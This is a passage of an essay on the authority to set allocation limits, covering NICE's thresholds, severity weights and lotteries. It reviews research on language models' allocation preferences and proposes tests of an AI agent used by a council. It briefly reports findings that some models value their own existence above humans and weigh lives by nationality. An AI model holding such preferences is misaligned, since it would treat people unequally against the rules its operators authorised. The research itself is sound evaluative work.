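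This is a good argument about authority, because health economists cannot calculate how many jobs are worth a given loss of health, and voters can remove ministers whose answer they dislike. But Roberts was talking about the total spent on health, which a government can raise without changing the threshold. If it raises the threshold without adding money, it moves resources from some patients to others. Elected ministers may be entitled to do that too, but they owe the patients who lose out a reason.

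Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that the government has not adequately justified the new NICE threshold. The change was not based on new evidence or on a claim that the opportunity cost had risen. By contrast, before NICE began giving extra weight to severe illness, it carried out a long review of its methods and consulted the public. It also considered giving extra weight to innovation and found no good moral or empirical case for it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre saw no sign of "any considered technical analysis" behind the new threshold. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues ask why analysts should work hard to estimate costs and benefits if they then compare the result with a number that came out of trade talks, and fear that the analysis will become "performative rather than informative".

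That worry is justified, but "performative" goes too far. A drug that costs £60,000 per QALY will normally still fail the test, so its maker has a reason to cut the price. NICE can still treat companies consistently. The comparison cannot show whether approving a drug improves health overall, but the old range could not reliably show that either. If the government believes the economic gains are worth some loss of health, NICE should say so in its manual, as Vallejo-Torres and colleagues recommend, and stop describing the threshold as an estimate of opportunity cost.

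The two sides' claims are often compatible. Ministers can have the authority to set a threshold and set it badly, even when economists who lack that authority have better reasons for a lower one. NICE, for example, had clear legal authority to set its old range but little evidence to support it.

The authority to set a limit is still connected to the reasons for it, because the government defended the new power as a way to increase democratic accountability. Parliament cannot hold ministers to account for effects it is not allowed to see. The government therefore weakened its claim to authority, as well as its case for the number, by withholding the assessment. Its argument against consultation has a similar flaw. DHSC said that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers. That may be true, but ministers could consult on it themselves, and they have promised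 only to engage "as appropriate".

The boundary of the power is also less firm than it looks. DHSC said it was vital that NICE keep control of its other methods, but the deal committed the government to one of them, the new EQ-5D value set. NICE welcomed the value set and had its own reasons for adopting it, so no conflict arose. If NICE had rejected it, the government would have promised the United States something that it says is for NICE to decide.

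### Five decisions in one allocation

The British system now divides authority by type of decision. Ministers set the threshold, NICE chooses most of the methods, and independent committees judge each treatment. An operator of an AI system can divide authority similarly. Suppose an elected local council runs the home-support service.

| Decision | Example | Who could hold the authority | What the AI agent may do |
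|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help people live safely at home | The elected council | Summarize evidence and public comments |
| Target | Applicant's and carer's gain over a year | A panel appointed by the council, including applicants and carers | Rank the same people under each target |
| Cut-off | 100 places a month, or a minimum gain | The council, or an official who answers to it for the budget | Calculate the effects of each option and apply the chosen one |
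| Exceptions | A place for someone below the cut-off | A named senior professional | Flag unusual cases |
| Individual case | One applicant's request | A named caseworker who can change the result | Gather facts, calculate the score and admit people in clear cases |

The agent can help with every row, but it should make final decisions only on the last. A caseworker can check each admission against the target and the cut-off, but has nothing similar to check the aim against. If the agent decided that the service should mainly save hospitals money, it could apply that aim without error to every applicant, and an audit of individual cases would find nothing wrong.

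Authority over the cut-off is harder to assign, because somebody may have to move it often. In the cold January with 500 referrals, the council could keep to 100 places and let the cut-off rise from 0.16 to 0.19 QALY. Or it could keep the cut-off at 0.16 and pay for more places, which would cost another £80,000 if 20 more people qualified. The council should decide beforehand which it will do and the most it will spend. The agent can then recalculate the cut-off every month without needing authority of its own.

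With 100 places, each exception an agent makes in one applicant's favor takes a place from someone else, who will probably never find out. A person, rather than the agent, should therefore decide whether to make an exception and put their name to the decision.

In individual cases, mistaken refusals need the most attention. A care worker will meet anyone the agent admits and may notice that the referral was wrong, but someone it turns away may not hear from the service again. A caseworker could confirm each of the 300 monthly refusals. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 hours a month, which a service that spends £400,000 can afford. This check would achieve little if the caseworker saw only the final score, or if managers discouraged disagreement with the agent. The caseworker also needs the authority that the Australian assessors lacked.

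### Defaults and gaps in the instructions

Operators do not always make these decisions. A supplier may ship a risk model with a cut-off of 0.5, or a triage system with a built-in definition of an urgent request, and a busy office may keep the default. If 500 general practices kept the same triage definition, the supplier would in effect have set the policy on same-day appointments for all their patients. No public body would have agreed to that policy, and each practice might think it was only using standard software.

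An operator can properly adopt a default as its own limit if it finds out what the setting is, compares it with alternatives and records why it kept it. The contract should therefore list every setting that affects who receives the good, and require the supplier to get approval before an update changes one. Suppliers may object that their settings are commercially sensitive, much as ministers said of the impact assessment. A supplier can have a good reason to keep its code secret, but a council that cannot find out where its own limit lies has not really set it, and should buy a different system.

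A language model can also set part of a limit when its instructions are vague. Suppose the council tells the agent to put people "in the greatest need" first. The agent then has to decide whether constant pain is worse than a high risk of falling, and whether loneliness counts as a need. Its answers will depend on its training, so the company that trained the model may influence the limit more than the council does, even though neither intended this.

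The council can tell the agent to refer a case to staff whenever the instructions don't settle it. The panel can then write a rule for similar cases. This will catch some gaps in the instructions, but not those where the agent makes a value judgment without identifying it as one, so staff also need to look for patterns in the decisions the agent did not refer.

### Alignment does not confer authority

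In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that developers cannot avoid the problem by using current methods to give a model good values, at least for morally controversial decisions. They consider three methods: crowdsourcing, which collects moral judgments from many people; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers; and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

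Schuster and Kilov argue that people affected by a controversial output need a good reason to accept it. The reason can be epistemic, meaning a reason to believe the output is right. It can also be political, meaning that because of who decided and how, people have a reason to go along with the output even if they think it is wrong. Schuster and Kilov conclude that none of the three methods provides either kind of reason when reasonable people disagree.

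Suppose the developer of the home-support service's model asked 10,000 people whether a carer's gain should count, and 60% said yes. The man who loses his place because he has no carer could reply that a 60% majority is poor evidence on a disputed moral question, and that nobody gave those 10,000 people the right to decide how his council shares out its care. A larger survey might partly answer his first objection, but not his second. If the developer instead wrote a principle in favor of carers into the model's constitution, the principle might be well argued, but the man would still have no political reason to defer to a software company.

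One reply is that the agent needs no authority of its own. A clerk who applies a benefits rule has no personal mandate, and people accept the clerk's decisions because a legislature made the rule. If the council chooses the aim and its panel chooses the target, the man can direct both complaints to them. Alignment then only has to make the agent follow their instructions faithfully.

This works only for choices that the council and its panel have actually made. Where their instructions have gaps, the agent falls back on its training, and Schuster and Kilov's objection applies in full. No set of instructions will cover every applicant, so the objection can't be removed entirely, but it matters less in practice when the operator leaves fewer controversial choices in the gaps. There are few such choices if the agent only has to judge whether a referral letter describes a fall, but a great many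 if it has to decide who deserves help.

### Whether people mind who decides

Whether the public accepts a decision is a separate question from whether the body that made it had the right to do so. Marco Lünich and Kimon Kieslich (2022) tested public reactions in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy of algorithmic decision-making* by surveying 1,602 people in Germany about the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines. Each respondent was randomly assigned a description in which either humans or an algorithm made the decision and either teachers or prisoners got priority.

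Lünich and Kieslich found that people's views about which group should come first and their general trust in algorithmic decision-making both affected how legitimate they found the allocation. The researchers had expected trust in the decision-maker to change the link between group preference and perceived legitimacy, but they found no such effect. They also detected no difference in that link between human and algorithmic decision-makers. They concluded that a trustworthy system will not necessarily be seen as legitimate.

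A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an operator has the authority to set a limit. People may be content only because the system favors a group they like, and they could stop supporting it as soon as its priorities change. Putting a human in charge may not win over those who dislike the result.

The experiment provides less evidence about fair procedure. Respondents judged a described allocation rather than being refused a vaccine themselves. The researchers varied who decided and who benefited, but not whether the decision-maker gave reasons or allowed appeals. According to Daniels and Sabin's theory, those features should help people accept a result they dislike. Testing this would require an experiment that offered reasons and appeals to only some respondents.

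## Testing a language model's own allocation judgments

Suppose the council tells its home-support agent only to "be fair" and "prioritize need." The agent still has to rank 400 people, and it fills the gaps in those instructions from its training. It may rank the same sort of person last every month. But nobody at the council chose that pattern, and the developer probably never thought about home support.

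Researchers call a model's tendency to choose one kind of case over another a preference, whether or not the model wants anything. An operator can measure these preferences before relying on a model, using methods that several research teams have demonstrated.

### Kidney choices by models and people

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They reused questions from earlier studies of people so they could compare the models' answers directly with human ones. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents, and each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

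When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always sided with the majority of people. But most people favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient in a pair about 17% of the time, while the models did so 0.2% to 6% of the time.

A second experiment tested combinations of attributes. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and might pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

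A model can agree with people about each attribute on its own and still choose different patients, because it weighs the attributes differently. In a third experiment, the models matched people on easy pairs of patients but often went against the majority on pairs that divided people. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Applicants close to a cut-off are likely to resemble the pairs that divided people, since they usually have different claims to the place.

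Dickerson and colleagues also offered a third option, flipping a coin. People used it in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information." This is a problem for a council that expects its agent to refer unclear cases to staff, because an agent that rarely classifies cases as unclear will rarely refer them.

### Blame and random choice

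A later study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found the opposite problem. It tested 12 models, seven of them with extended reasoning both on and off. The models had to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had harmed their own health, for instance by smoking or drinking heavily. In an earlier human study, 67.6% of answers gave the kidney to the other patient, and most of the rest left it to chance. The models mostly left it to chance. They gave the kidney to the other patient in only 9.4% of answers with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off.

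The models rated the patient's responsibility for the behavior at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42 on average. But the models rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. They also made more allowance for patients who had not known the risks. Among models without reasoning, the share of answers favoring the less culpable patient fell from 37.4% when the other patient had known the risks to 12.6% when that patient had had no access to the information, while people's answers changed little.

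Hosseini and colleagues point to the scenario to explain the difference between the two studies. Their two patients differed only in blame, because they were otherwise identical and the behavior had equal medical effects. In the earlier study, a model might have favored lighter drinkers because it predicted a better transplant outcome. The wording of the random option doesn't explain the difference, because Hosseini and colleagues got similar results when they called it a coin flip. Most of the models in the later study were also newer, which could account for some of the change. Llama 4 Scout was one of the exceptions. It almost always chose the less culpable patient and never chose at random. An operator who switched suppliers could therefore reverse its policy on blame even if its instructions stayed the same.

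### Stricter standards of fairness

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge their own share of a division. In the study's scenario, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and the person or model answering plays one of the pirates. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of 150 people, who each answered ten questions.

Some of the divisions were envy-free, meaning that no pirate would rather have another's share. Others met weaker standards, such as the maximin share, which guarantees each pirate at least as much value as they could secure by dividing the treasure into four lots and taking the worst. Across all versions of the experiment, people judged 81% of the envy-free divisions fair and 46% of those that met only the maximin standard. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 100% and 0.7%. DeepSeek-70B was much closer to people,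 at 82% and 42%. More advanced models did not agree with people more often. The small Phi-4 model agreed most often, matching 67% of individual answers.

The models also applied different standards depending on the question. People were much more likely to call their share acceptable (73%) than to keep it when offered a swap (31%), and most models shifted in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, calling its share acceptable 25% of the time and keeping it 46% of the time. In the written reasoning of three models, the researchers found that the models usually checked whether they had a fair share when asked about acceptability, but mainly considered their own gain when asked about swapping, unless the division was envy-free.

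Playing a pirate is very different from deciding who gets home care, so these percentages are weak evidence of how an agent would rank applicants. The strictness is still a concern. When 400 people want 100 places, no way of handing out whole places is envy-free, because the 300 people left out would envy those who got one. An agent that considers only envy-free allocations fair has no acceptable option, and its operator can't predict what it will do instead.

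### Why fine-tuning worked in one study and failed in another

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 kidney allocation decisions made by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The models' accuracy in predicting those decisions rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. They also learned to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

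Han and colleagues had worse results with 1,190 human answers about the treasure. Phi-4 became more accurate on questions about acceptable shares, but only because it started answering "yes" every time. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by over 40% on questions about swapping. In the kidney study, the same Gemma model's accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, so the choice of model can't fully explain the worse results.

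The kidney study had more than three times as many examples as the treasure study, and its task was simpler. Each patient was described by three facts, and a decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no tests) predicted 77.6% of the choices, better than any of the fine-tuned language models. The treasure task involved the values of ten items, up to four shares and two kinds of question. Most people also answered "yes" to the acceptability questions, so a model that always said "yes" would usually be right. The tests also differed, because Han and colleagues kept every test scenario out of the training data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the simplicity of the kidney task is probably the main reason for its better results. Referral letters contain many facts in no fixed order, so a home-support service should expect results closer to those of the treasure study.

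### Formulas and what they leave out

An operator could avoid some of these problems by using the language model only to find facts in each letter, then weighing those facts with a written formula. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives some support for this. A simple weighted sum of attributes predicted 82.3% of people's further choices about heart transplants. Language models predicted at most 79.2%, although they were also given people's explanations. The difference is small, but anyone can inspect the formula's weights.

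A simple formula that adds the same number of points for every year of waiting or every dependent would misrepresent some people's judgments. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules in which an attribute's weight did not rise steadily. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewers had said that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.

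The participants also gave different reasons for counting the same fact. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, while others thought that people who had waited longest deserved their turn. The two views would lead to different decisions about a patient who had waited for years but remained fairly well. Four participants changed their minds during the interview and six were unsure of some of their judgments, which a dataset of final choices would not show. Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but they give a panel good grounds to discuss cases and reasons before it settles on weights, and to allow thresholds in its formula where its members think in thresholds.

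### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most widely discussed claim about models' preferences. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair, they asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as an answer.

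The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how strongly the model's choices favor it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μx with variance σx². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best fitted each model's choices. The fit was good for large models, which rarely contradicted themselves by choosing x over y, y over z and z over x.

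Utilities like these imply exchange rates. If saving ten people in one country has the same utility as saving one person in another, the rate is ten to one. Arctotherium's blog post *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* repeated the best-known result, that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives roughly 20 times as much as American lives. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that some models valued themselves above humans.

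Such ratios can exaggerate small differences. If each doubling of the number of people saved adds only 0.25 to the utility, a utility gap of 1 between two countries equals four doublings, or a rate of 16 to 1. The question also describes two states of the world, with no scarce good to hand out and no option to treat people equally, so a model's answer might not match how it would allocate care.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the rates hold when the model's task changes, in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order barely changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 3.68 times. In a related experiment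 on preferences between countries, changing the task significantly altered one model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while changing only the wording did so in 10%.

A shift of that size, a factor of 2.47, would only reduce a rate of 20 to 1 to about 8 to 1. But it does show that an operator can't measure a model's values once, with a bare question, and assume they will hold in a working system. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to the choices of seven newer models correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices, but it also reports a gap between those utilities and how the models behaved. The exchange rates are therefore a good reason to test whether an agent treats people equally, but they don't reliably predict the result.

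### A test procedure

These studies suggest that an operator could test an agent before using it by comparing the agent's choices, since its stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning.

1. Write the authorized rule as a list of weights. Include the facts that should have no weight, such as a person's nationality or how well the referral letter is written.
2. Prepare matched cases that differ in one attribute. State the expected benefit in both, or the agent may use the attribute to predict benefit, as models may have done with drinking in the kidney study.
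3. Present each pair in both orders and in several wordings, with the instructions and document formats that the agent will have in real use. Merely describing Patient B first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36% of the kidney questions.
4. Run each version many times, and use many different cases. Repeating one case shows how variable the agent is on that case, but not whether it treats other applicants in the same way.
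5. Work out the weights that the agent's choices imply, by changing the benefit to one person until the agent chooses each person equally often.
6. Compare those weights with the authorized ones, using a margin of error that the operator fixed beforehand.
7. Repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model or anyone changes its instructions.

Steps 4 and 6 measure different things. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had three models decide which patient in each of 200 pairs a doctor should see first, and ran each model three times. He measured how often the models agreed with his own decisions and how often each gave the same answer across runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' average agreement with him was 0.17 to 0.23, and 0.01 to 0.11 on hard cases. Giving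 the models examples of his decisions sometimes worsened their results. A model's answers can be consistent but still wrong. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which checks whether models' answers about flights and rentals fit a single set of values, points out that passing such a check would not prove those values match the person's own.

The home-support panel decided to rank people by their own gain plus their carer's gain over a year, weighted equally. Suppose the agent compares applicants near the cut-off in pairs. The testers describe one applicant who would gain 0.12 QALY and whose carer would gain 0.06, for a total of 0.18. The other applicant has no carer, and the testers vary that person's gain. At each level of gain, they run every combination of two orders and two wordings 20 times, for 80 runs.

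| Gain of the applicant without a carer | Times the agent chose the applicant with a carer | Choice under the panel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 QALY | 60 of 80 | Applicant with a carer |
| 0.15 QALY | 40 of 80 | Applicant with a carer |
| 0.16 QALY | 20 of 80 | Applicant with a carer |
| 0.18 QALY | 4 of 80 | Tie |

The agent is evenly split when the second applicant would gain 0.15 QALY, so it values the first applicant's claim at 0.15 instead of 0.18. It is counting the carer's 0.06 as only 0.03, which makes its implied weight for carers half of what the panel decided. The third row matches the case of the woman and the man who competed for the last place. Under the panel's rule, she gets the place, but the agent would give it to him three times out of four.

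The testers then check whether the agent gives weight to a fact that should have none. They give both applicants the same expected gain and describe one as a heavy drinker. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either applicant only when the heavy drinker would gain an extra 0.025 QALY. It is then in effect subtracting about nine days of full health for drinking, a penalty that no one with authority over the service approved.

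Testing five attributes at four levels, with 30 pairs of applicants, would take 5 × 4 × 30 × 80 = 48,000 comparisons. That is too many for a committee but easy for software, and Trhlik and colleagues ran more than 1.2 million. If the agent failed, the council could write clearer instructions or move the weighing into a formula, then repeat the test with some cases not used to fix the fault. The council should also compare the results with a sample of live decisions, in case the agent behaves differently in use.

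### Whether public opinion is the right standard

Most of these experiments treat human answers as the benchmark and call a model misaligned when it departs from them. Public opinion has some claim to this role because the people affected by a limit may notice considerations that experts and developers missed, such as whether a patient has children. Han and colleagues also warn that a model with a stricter standard could reject divisions that the people it represents would have accepted, leaving everyone worse off.

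But a majority can be wrong, and the study of blame is a good example. Most people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health, and whether the other patient could have known the risks hardly affected their answers. It had more effect on the models' answers, which many ethicists would consider an improvement. Hosseini and colleagues don't endorse either side, and say there is no consensus on whether behavior should affect who gets care.

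In the hardest cases the majority is small. Keswani and colleagues' participants split 12 to 8 on one pair of patients, so a model that always sided with the 12 would match the majority but never act on the view of the other eight. The samples are also narrow, since most participants came from Western countries. Participants answered only brief written questions about strangers. Schuster and Kilov also argue that a survey doesn't give its respondents the right to decide how a council shares out its care.

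An agent should therefore be tested against the rule that the responsible body authorized. If the council has decided to ignore blame, an agent that copied the 67.6% would be breaking the council's rule. The rule itself may be bad, though, and an agent that applied it faithfully could still pass every test. Surveys and interviews are most useful as evidence when the panel chooses the rule, and later as a reason to reconsider it. If most local people would give more weight to carers than the panel did, the panel should hear their reasons and decide whether to change the weight. The agent should keep using the old weight until the panel changes it.

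## Exceptions, near-ties and lotteries

A cut-off can lead to opposite outcomes for people who may be almost identical. Suppose the home-support agent converts each applicant's estimated gain into a score from 0 to 100. This month the 100th place goes to someone who scores 63, and the next applicant, who scores 61, gets nothing. The council can explain why it ranks people by gain and why it pays for 100 places, but it still has to justify treating these two people so differently when the agent may have ranked them in the wrong order.

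### What a two-point gap shows

Suppose assessors have visited a sample of applicants and found that the agent's scores have a standard error of 5 points, so about two-thirds of them are within 5 points of the truth. If the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The higher scorer would truly gain more with probability Φ(2 ÷ 7.1), or about 61%, where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. That is only a little better than a coin toss. The gap would have to be almost 12 points for the service to be 95% sure.

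Measuring again helps only a little. If a second assessor, no more accurate than the agent, also scored both people and the average gap was still 2 points, the probability that the higher scorer has the stronger claim would rise only to about 66%. The calculation also covers only random error. If the scores are biased against a group, an applicant from that group who scores 61 may well have the stronger claim.

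An operator can soften the line by letting people judge the close cases, by publishing exceptions, or by drawing lots.

### Judgment inside a band

NICE tells its committees to use a band of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY rather than a precise maximum (NICE 2022, last updated March 2026). Below £25,000, a committee decides mainly on the cost-effectiveness estimate, and if it refuses the treatment, it must explain its doubts about the model or the evidence. Above £25,000, it must also consider how certain the estimate is, whether the treatment has benefits that QALYs miss, and how it affects health inequalities. These factors matter more as the cost approaches £35,000, and beyond that the committee needs an "increasingly stronger case" for the treatment. Committees may accept more uncertainty about treatments for children or for rare diseases, where good evidence is hard to collect, but they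 want more certainty when a treatment would use a lot of NHS resources.

A small rise in cost therefore makes approval slightly harder but doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The risk is that committees will use their discretion differently. *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs* (Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 53 appraisals from the year before the NICE threshold rose. Committees routinely stated the cost per QALY they would accept, such as "around £20,000" or a figure toward the upper end of the range, and justified it from the manual. The researchers found no clear trend across committees or over time, and no notable move toward higher figures after the government announced the new range. This is good evidence against drift. But the study analyzed what committees wrote, so it can't show whether two committees would have chosen the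 same figure for the same drug.

The home-support service could similarly send everyone who scores between 55 and 70 to a caseworker. That is justified if the caseworker can learn something the score leaves out. For example, the caseworker might find out by phone that the daughter who looks after an applicant is about to move away. If the caseworker sees only the same letter and score, they can add only their personal leanings, and a lottery would be fairer.

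### Severity weights

When an operator can foresee which people the ordinary rule will treat badly, it can write an exception in advance. NICE does this for severe conditions by giving extra weight to the QALYs that patients gain. It measures severity by "shortfall," the future health that patients lose under current care compared with other people of the same age and sex. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and proportional shortfall is the share lost.

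| Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Weight | Top of the normal range after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85% | Under 12 QALYs | 1 | £35,000 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 QALYs | 1.2 | £42,000 |
| At least 95% | At least 18 QALYs | 1.7 | £59,500 |

NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. A young patient who would expect 25 QALYs without the illness but will have only 6 loses 19 QALYs, or 76%. The proportional loss is too small for extra weight, but the absolute loss gives a weight of 1.7. An older patient who would expect 8 QALYs and will have 0.3 loses only 7.7, but that is 96% of the total, so the weight is also 1.7.

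Anyone can check these rules, and they commit NICE to treating similar conditions alike. The numbers are less well justified. NICE set the weights to have the same overall opportunity cost as an earlier rule that favored treatments at the end of life, a reason based on the budget and not on how much extra weight severity deserves. In OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, members of the public began giving priority at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does. A public dialogue that NICE commissioned has recommended testing whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and that work was still under way in March 2026.

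The steps also create new sharp cutoffs. NICE treats a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY as costing about £29,400 with a weight of 1.7 and £41,700 with a weight of 1.2, so a drug for a condition that takes 95% of patients' future health can qualify when an equally expensive drug for one that takes 94% does not. NICE gives the higher weight to a condition exactly on a boundary, but this doesn't remove the jump between weights.

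A sliding weight would avoid the problem. Suppose the home-support panel wants to favor people in poor health, and the cut-off is a gain of 0.16 QALY. Two applicants would each gain 0.15 QALY, and their current health is 0.39 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is full health. If the panel gives a weight of 1.2 to everyone below 0.40, the first applicant's gain counts as 0.18 and the second's stays at 0.15, so only the first gets a place. If the weight instead rises steadily from 1 at a health of 0.60 to 1.2 at 0.20, their gains count as 0.166 and 0.164, and both get places.

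### The separate limit for ultra-rare diseases

NICE assesses some treatments for ultra-rare diseases in a separate program, with a limit of £100,000 per QALY. If a treatment brings each patient more than 10 QALYs, the limit rises in equal steps to £300,000 at 30 QALYs. The limit rises gradually, but entry to the program depends partly on fixed cutoffs. NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* (2025) requires that the disease affect no more than 1 person in 50,000 in England and that no more than 300 people be eligible for the treatment. The disease must also be lifelong and exceptionally burdensome, and the treatment must be new and likely to bring substantial benefit where existing care is inadequate. Board members vote on each criterion, and NICE publishes their reasons.

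NICE admits that each approval under this program takes resources from care expected to produce more health. If a QALY costs £15,000 elsewhere in the NHS, paying £100,000 for one deprives other patients of almost seven. NICE defends this as fairer access for very small groups and as an incentive for research that companies might otherwise not do. Those reasons support some extra priority for rarity, but they don't explain why it should vanish when the number of eligible patients goes from 300 to 301.

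In pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line*, two managers at the drug company Ascendis Pharma complain that many treatments for rare diseases fall between NICE's standard route and its ultra-rare one. Their company would benefit from a more generous rule, but the gap does exist. NICE says it has to keep the ultra-rare route small to limit the losses to other patients. A limit that fell gradually as the number of patients rose could also contain those losses, though NICE would then have to defend a schedule of prices.

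When a favourable route is hard to enter, being classified as eligible for it is very valuable. Tofersen is a drug for a form of motor neurone disease (MND) that is caused by a fault in the SOD1 gene and affects an estimated 60 to 100 people in the United Kingdom. NICE put it on the standard route in 2023 and kept it there after challenges from Biogen, the manufacturer. The MND Association (2024) reported that NICE did not consider SOD1 MND a clinically distinct disease, and MND as a whole is too common to qualify for the ultra-rare route. Biogen then declined to submit evidence. After patient groups campaigned and more than 15,000 people signed a petition, NICE's board moved the drug to the ultra-rare route in October 2024, according to My Name'5 Doddie Foundation's *NICE revises decision regarding tofersen* (2024).

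The campaign may not have caused the change, and the board may have been right. NICE published a checklist of the criteria for tofersen (2024), so others can examine its reasons. But a group with no charity or manufacturer behind it would have struggled to get the question reopened. The exception did not guarantee approval. My Name'5 Doddie Foundation's *Tofersen update* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the committee made a preliminary decision against tofersen and asked Biogen for further analyses. The committee thought the benefits too uncertain to justify the cost.

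### The case for a lottery

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that many such allocations should be partly random. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires that a person receive a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them outright ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction." Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim surely deserves some chance. Stronger claims should therefore have better odds without completely overriding weaker ones.

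In the simplest weighted lottery, each person's chance in a draw is their score divided by the total of all the scores still in it. An operator could also weight the draw by how likely each person is to have the stronger claim. For the two applicants who compete for the last place, the rules give these chances:

| Rule | Scores 63 | Scores 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 0% |
| Lottery weighted by the probability of truly ranking higher | 61% | 39% |
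| Lottery weighted by score | 51% | 49% |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% |

An equal lottery is best when the operator has no good reason to think one claim is stronger, and it is the easiest to explain. If the scores carry some information, a draw weighted by probability uses that information without exaggerating it.

Jain and colleagues' other main argument is about people who apply to several institutions. Suppose the same 400 people apply to four services, each with 100 places. About 32% of the applicants (0.75⁴) get nothing if the services rank them independently, but 75% get nothing if all four use the same model, because the same 300 people lose every time. The researchers note that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies buy hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue. This is evidence that institutions share suppliers, but it doesn't measure how often they reject the same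 people.

Most people can apply to only one council for home support, but a similar problem arises over time. An applicant who ranks 110th every month never gets a place. If a lottery gave that applicant a 50% chance each month, the probability of missing out three times in a row would be one in eight.

### Lost benefit and public acceptance

A lottery will sometimes give a place to someone who would gain less than someone who misses out. Brad Hooker, another philosopher, argued against Broome that a weighted lottery would be very unfair if a person who stood to lose a finger won the medicine that another needed to survive. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and propose a partial lottery, which leaves the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw. In the home-support service, the top 50 applicants would get places outright and the next 100 would enter a draw for the remaining 50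 places.

They simulated this design for services that can admit a quarter of applicants. When most claims were of middling strength, the expected benefit fell by about 2%, and with at least three services, the share of people refused by every service fell by more than 20%. They also tested it on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay out of work for a year or more. Strict ranking picked such people only 63.3% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that rate by 0.8%.

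Jain and colleagues overstate the uncertainty of the scores when they suggest that the lost benefit may be an illusion. A 61% chance of being right is better than 50%, and their own results show that the difference adds up over thousands of decisions. An equal draw between the two applicants gives up one point of expected gain on average. That is a small loss when the good is a month of home support, but if the good were a liver, a 2% loss could mean deaths, and the operator would need a much narrower band.

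A partial lottery still has a sharp limit, because the applicant ranked 150th has a chance and the one ranked 151st has none. The operator can make the odds fall gradually by basing them on the probability that each person's true score is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 62 and a standard error of 5, that probability is 95% for someone who scores 70, 42% for someone who scores 61, and under 1% for someone who scores 50. Jain and colleagues do something similar by retraining the model on different samples of its data. People whom every version would admit get a place, and the others enter a draw weighted by the share of versions that would admit them. For one type of model, this lowered performance by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a draw around the cut-off that randomized as many places.

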